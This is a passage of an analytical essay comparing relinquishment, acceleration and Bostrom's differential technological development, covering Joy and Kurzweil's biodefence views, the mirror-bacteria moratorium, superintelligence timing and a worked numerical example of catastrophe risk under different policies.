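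Kurzweil may have exaggerated his distance from Joy, who wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies and never asked for an end to all nanotechnology. But Joy did want to restrict knowledge, and this gives him a serious answer to Kurzweil. If researchers may study everything except the final dangerous machine, their published work will make that machine easier to build, and a ban on the last step won't stop people who are willing to break it.

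Kurzweil relied on defences to deal with the others, and found the record of computer viruses reassuring. He estimated that the harm done by viruses is less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that they are rarely deadly, but expected people to respond more vigorously to a threat that was. The comparison leaves out that computer defences improve because their designers learn from each attack, whereas a sufficiently destructive replicator might leave no opportunity to learn.

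### Joy's turn towards defence

By 2003 Joy was putting more emphasis on helping defenders. He told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay, but that people should also do all they could to give "the good guys a head start".

Two years later Joy and Kurzweil agreed on a case. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the US government had put its full genome in a public database. In their *New York Times* article *A recipe for destruction* (2005), they called publishing the genome extremely foolish. They argued that making the virus from its genome would be easier than making an atomic bomb from its design, because the virus requires no plutonium or enriched uranium. They said scientists could have published useful findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the virus was so deadly, and shared the complete sequence only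 with researchers who met security requirements.

The article also called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against natural and artificial viruses. Joy, who had used the original Manhattan Project as a warning, now wanted a similar effort for defence, along with a narrow restriction on publishing.

Joy had joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins early in 2005, and in February 2006 the firm announced a $200 million fund for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. In a talk that month, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he traced the fund to the newspaper article, which had worried his partners. They looked into the world's preparations for a pandemic and found many gaps. They planned to speed up about ten projects, including rapid tests, new antiviral drugs and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly.

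The fund had some lasting effect. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020) lists several companies the fund had backed that were working on COVID-19, among them Novavax, which was about to test a vaccine. One of the fund's partners had also lobbied for the creation of BARDA, the US agency that pays for vaccines and drugs for health emergencies. But Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund, so private investors did not provide the sustained effort the article had called for.

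Joy still did not think defence was enough. In the talk he said that more technology could not solve the problem of managing technology, and that attackers kept an advantage because causing harm is easier than preventing every kind of harm. He wanted to limit access to some information. This was a milder demand than his in 2000, since scientists could still make a dangerous discovery if they kept the details among themselves. But the restriction fails permanently once someone publishes the information, as had already happened with the 1918 genome.

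His other proposal was compulsory insurance. In Huang's *How much do we need to know?* (2006), Joy explained that insurers would make dangerous products expensive and drive the worst off the market. That could work for a contaminated drug or a local outbreak, but not for the extreme cases in his essay. Joy himself had cited Forrest's objection to relying on liability, that no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, and the same objection applies to insurers.

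### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently tried something close to relinquishment. The amino acids in living things are almost all "left-handed" and the sugars in their DNA "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had themselves worked towards it.

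Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species. In the Think Global Health article, two of the scientists report that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks.

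Joy had told Reiss that only a catastrophe would make scientists accept limits on their work. The biologists instead acted early and out of professional responsibility, as he had hoped, accepting a limit at least a decade before anyone could build a mirror organism. But their limit is the narrow kind that Kurzweil preferred. They want work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these might make good medicines and cannot reproduce.

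The scientists also gave up relatively little. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules without mirror cells, and no company was selling a product that depended on mirror bacteria. The episode is good evidence that scientists will abandon a distant goal with modest benefits, but much weaker evidence that they would abandon a profitable technology that is nearly ready.

Built-in safeguards may not help. Mirror bacteria could be made to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, much as the Foresight guidelines suggest for artificial replicators. But the two scientists think that once any mirror bacterium exists, someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove such a safeguard. So they want to stop anyone from creating the first one, and they think scientific self-restraint will have to become law.

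Progress towards such a law has been slow. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult despite wide agreement about the danger. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates that it could be created in 10 to 30 years. Chemists are making larger mirror proteins, and biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Both lines of work have good uses but also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Regulators would have to decide which of these steps to forbid, which will become harder if mirror cells turn out to be the cheapest way to make mirror medicines.

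## Bostrom's principle between acceleration and relinquishment

Some of Joy's critics wanted to speed up the technologies he feared. In May 2000, a month after Joy's essay, the philosopher Max More defended a version of acceleration, the position that technology in general should advance as fast as possible. More was a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

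In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He thought it unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. Like Kurzweil, he expected partial relinquishment to leave powerful technologies with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to advance faster, so that they would have the knowledge to defend themselves.

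Max More accepted the narrow, voluntary relinquishment that Kurzweil favoured. He also wanted developers to concentrate on protection, including defences against nanotechnology and faster ways of disabling engineered germs. His version of acceleration therefore already favours defence, but it has no policy for slowing the dangerous technologies. It also depends on faster research in open societies helping defenders more than attackers, which is doubtful when anyone can read the results.

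More's ethical objection was that delay would harm the billions of people who suffer from diseases that new technology might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment looks as easy to choose only if it also requires little sacrifice and is likely to work, and More thought neither was true. This is a fair criticism of Joy, who said little about what relinquishment would sacrifice. But More also wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved our odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge more. That is harder to accept, since extinction would also end the search.

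### Changing the order

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He agreed with More that some technologies cannot be stopped. In section 9.4 he argued that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories.

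An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. The ozone layer, for example, can still recover if a few people go on using chemicals that destroy it. But a single breach of a ban on replicators could be fatal if it released one able to survive in the natural environment. Such a ban would therefore have to be perfect, which Bostrom thought extremely difficult to achieve.

Bostrom concluded that people should focus on the rate at which technologies develop and, where possible, the order in which they arrive. He called this differential technological development, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

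For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities, because a technology is very hard to contain once many people share it. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons and their delivery systems for as long as possible.

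Many advances help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom considered these neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them, in which case they are useful because they increase its lead over potential enemies. This resembles Drexler's reliance on a trustworthy leading force, and it also leaves open who decides which countries are responsible.

### Common ground with relinquishment

Bostrom shared Joy's willingness to delay, and he was prepared to enforce a delay. In section 9.3 he imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that others would soon follow, and that dangerous replicators were much easier to build than a defence. In this scenario, designs for the replicators might already be on the internet. He argued that the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until reliable defences were in place.

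Bostrom proposed that governments temporarily limit the uses of assemblers and monitor everyone who had them. He did not think a ban was necessary. Countries that refused to take part would face persuasion, then pressure, and finally force. He argued that developing the technology without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody, because it would endanger the whole world. He wanted any intervention to be no larger than necessary, and suggested compensating the country's people.

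This plan is in some tension with his view that bans leak, since the temporary controls must not leak either. But like Drexler's selective delay, they have to last for less time than a ban. A system of controls with a 2% chance of failing in any year has about a 10% chance of failing within five years and a 64% chance within fifty. The use of force is a larger difficulty. Drexler had rejected suppressing the technology by conquest partly because rivals had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom did not explain how to coerce a country that has them.

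Bostrom was less hopeful than Joy about restricting knowledge. Australian researchers had recently modified a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. The new virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the researchers quickly published their work. He found it hard to see how anyone could contain the results of such open research, however dangerous.

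### Common ground with acceleration

Bostrom agreed with More that a permanent end to progress would be a disaster. His definition of existential disaster includes "technological arrest", because a humanity that survived but never developed advanced technology would have lost most of its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could burn just enough fuel to hover, but it would eventually crash, so it is better to burn more and escape the Earth's gravity.

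This is an objection to stopping technology altogether, which Joy had not proposed. It also supports haste much less than More's argument does. More counted the people who die during each year of delay, whereas Bostrom considered all future generations and wrote that even a delay of several million years would be brief if humanity then made good use of its resources. On that view, the safety of technological development matters far more than its speed.

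Bostrom made an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the 2002 paper he wanted it developed early, although he listed a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction. He thought people would have to face that danger at some point anyway. A superintelligence could speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the period of vulnerability, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

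Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk, and that superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk if it came first. The total risk is then 20% if superintelligence comes first and 28% if nanotechnology does. But if the extra years of preparation would halve the risk from superintelligence, the total risk with nanotechnology first falls to 19%. The argument for developing superintelligence early therefore depends on how much waiting would reduce its risk.

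### His later views on superintelligence

Bostrom became more cautious about some of the technologies he had wanted to promote. In 2002 he saw a strong case for pursuing information technology "as vigorously as possible". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that people should probably not celebrate faster computer hardware, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book.

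Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the question from the viewpoint of people alive today. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately is better for them than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

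which is true for any risk below about 97%.

They may do better still by waiting while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. He summed up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the capability quickly, then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

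Bostrom did not recommend any particular policy, and he listed many ways a pause could do harm, such as driving the work underground or becoming permanent. He found it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. This resembles Drexler's selective delay and has the same limit, because the pause can last only until a rival catches up. He thought any current lead was a matter of months.

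In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a note introducing the paper online, Bostrom stressed that he had left out the effect on existential risk and that any overall judgement would have to include that effect. This is a very large omission by his own earlier standards, so the paper does not show that he now favours speed all things considered.

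### What Bostrom added to Drexler

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom cited *Engines of Creation* on active shields and the difficulty of regulating nanotechnology, but he did not cite More's essay. In a note he credited the controversy over Joy's article with drawing attention to some of the dangers the paper discussed. He thanked Joy for discussions, and Freitas and Gubrud for comments. He had presented an earlier version in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's senior associates.

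Bostrom therefore knew Drexler's and Joy's arguments, but this does not establish where he got the principle. Section 9.4 cites neither of them, and he introduced the term as his own.

Drexler had already worked out most of the reasoning about replicators, including the case for delaying dangerous advances while speeding up defences. Bostrom turned this into a general rule about the order in which to develop any set of technologies. The rule also allows comparisons between fields, such as whether superintelligence should come before nanotechnology.

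Bostrom later restated the principle with small changes. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of the 2014 book, the technologies to slow are those that "raise the level of existential risk". The version in his 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also favours technologies that protect against natural dangers. In *Differential Technology Development*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg credits the idea to the 2014 book, but the 2002 paper had already named and defined it.

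### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to compare the three positions. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and an adequate defence in year 16, and that each undefended year carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over n undefended years is:

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With six undefended years, this is 26.5%. The table shows what happens under other policies.

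| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Undefended years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 | 26.5% |
| All technology twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 14.3% |
| The same, with yearly risk doubled to 10% | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 27.1% |
| Danger delayed, defence hurried | Year 11 | Year 13 | 2 | 9.8% |
| A ban that fails | When the ban fails | 18 years later | 18 | 60.3% |

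Acceleration helps if the yearly risk stays the same, because people spend less time undefended. But the yearly risk might rise if the dangerous technology also spreads and improves twice as fast. If the yearly risk doubles, acceleration doesn't reduce the total risk.

The failed ban is so dangerous because law-abiding researchers have stopped working on the defence as well. Someone breaks the ban in secret, and everyone else then needs 18 years to catch up. If the ban carries no risk while it holds, and p is its chance of holding, it is safer than changing the order only when

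(1 − p) × 60.3% < 9.8%,

so p must be above about 84%. This figure depends heavily on the 18 years. If researchers could keep working on defences during the ban and needed only eight years after it failed, a 71% chance of holding would be enough.

The example also assumes that the defence works perfectly from the start, and it ignores the risk of war over enforcement. Above all, it omits lost benefits. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose the dangerous technology would also prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption for acceleration. Doubling all speeds would bring the technology six years earlier than changing the order, and save about 370 million people. Changing the order makes catastrophe about 4.5 percentage points less likely than doubling all speeds at the same yearly risk, which avoids an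 expected 360 million deaths in a population of eight billion. The two policies would then be about equally good for people alive today, but anyone who also counts future generations should strongly prefer changing the order.

### Whether anyone can control the order

Research on defence often helps attackers too. For instance, the replicators that Drexler wanted to design for testing a shield would be dangerous if anyone stole the blueprints. If work on the defence in the numerical example brings both technologies forward by three years, the world is still undefended for six years and the risk is still 26.5%.

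Some defences have much less in common with the threat. Masks and air filters do not help anyone design a virus. Sandberg gives the example of encryption that resists quantum computers, which engineers can develop without making it easier to build a quantum computer. The principle is most useful in these cases and least useful when defenders have to build the weapon to study it.

Slowing a technology may also require the enforcement that Bostrom thought would fail, since those who would resist a ban would also resist a delay. Sandberg reviewed past restrictions and found none that was completely effective. Restrictions worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it, and neither is true of nanotechnology.

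But a restriction can slow research even if some people evade it. Recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of prohibition, yet scientific research on them fell drastically because scientists usually work openly and need legal funding. This suggests that a restriction could also slow a project as large as building the first assembler, but it may hold back scientists working on defences too.

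Speeding up a defence is easier because it does not need everyone's agreement. Sandberg points out that one willing funder may be enough, even if all the others mistakenly turn the project down. In the worked example, bringing the defence forward to year 13 without delaying the danger reduces the risk from 26.5% to 14.3%. Adding the one-year delay reduces it to 9.8%.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts most of his effort into the half of the principle that calls for accelerating protective technologies. In *d/acc: one year later*, an essay from January 2025, he advocates defensive acceleration, which means building technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. He also wants a way to slow AI in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. That would need the cooperation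 of governments or chip makers, so his position still requires some enforcement.

Bostrom later put more weight on enforcement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considered technologies that would let a small group devastate civilisation. He called a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", and thought that any restriction on technological development would offer only limited protection. He gave more attention to extremely effective policing and global governance. These might make it possible to control the order in which technologies are developed, but they would also create the kind of power that the Foresight Institute now fears.

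Finally, people may misjudge which technologies are dangerous. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, expected it to make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

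Sandberg thinks such judgements are easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Replicators that feed on living matter are similar, in that they are dangerous because they copy themselves.

It is harder to predict when a technology will arrive. A government that had planned for assemblers by 2020, the date Joy's forecast suggested, would have hurried to build shields against machines that still do not exist. AI has meanwhile advanced much faster than molecular manufacturing, so the order Bostrom preferred in 2002, superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, now looks likely.
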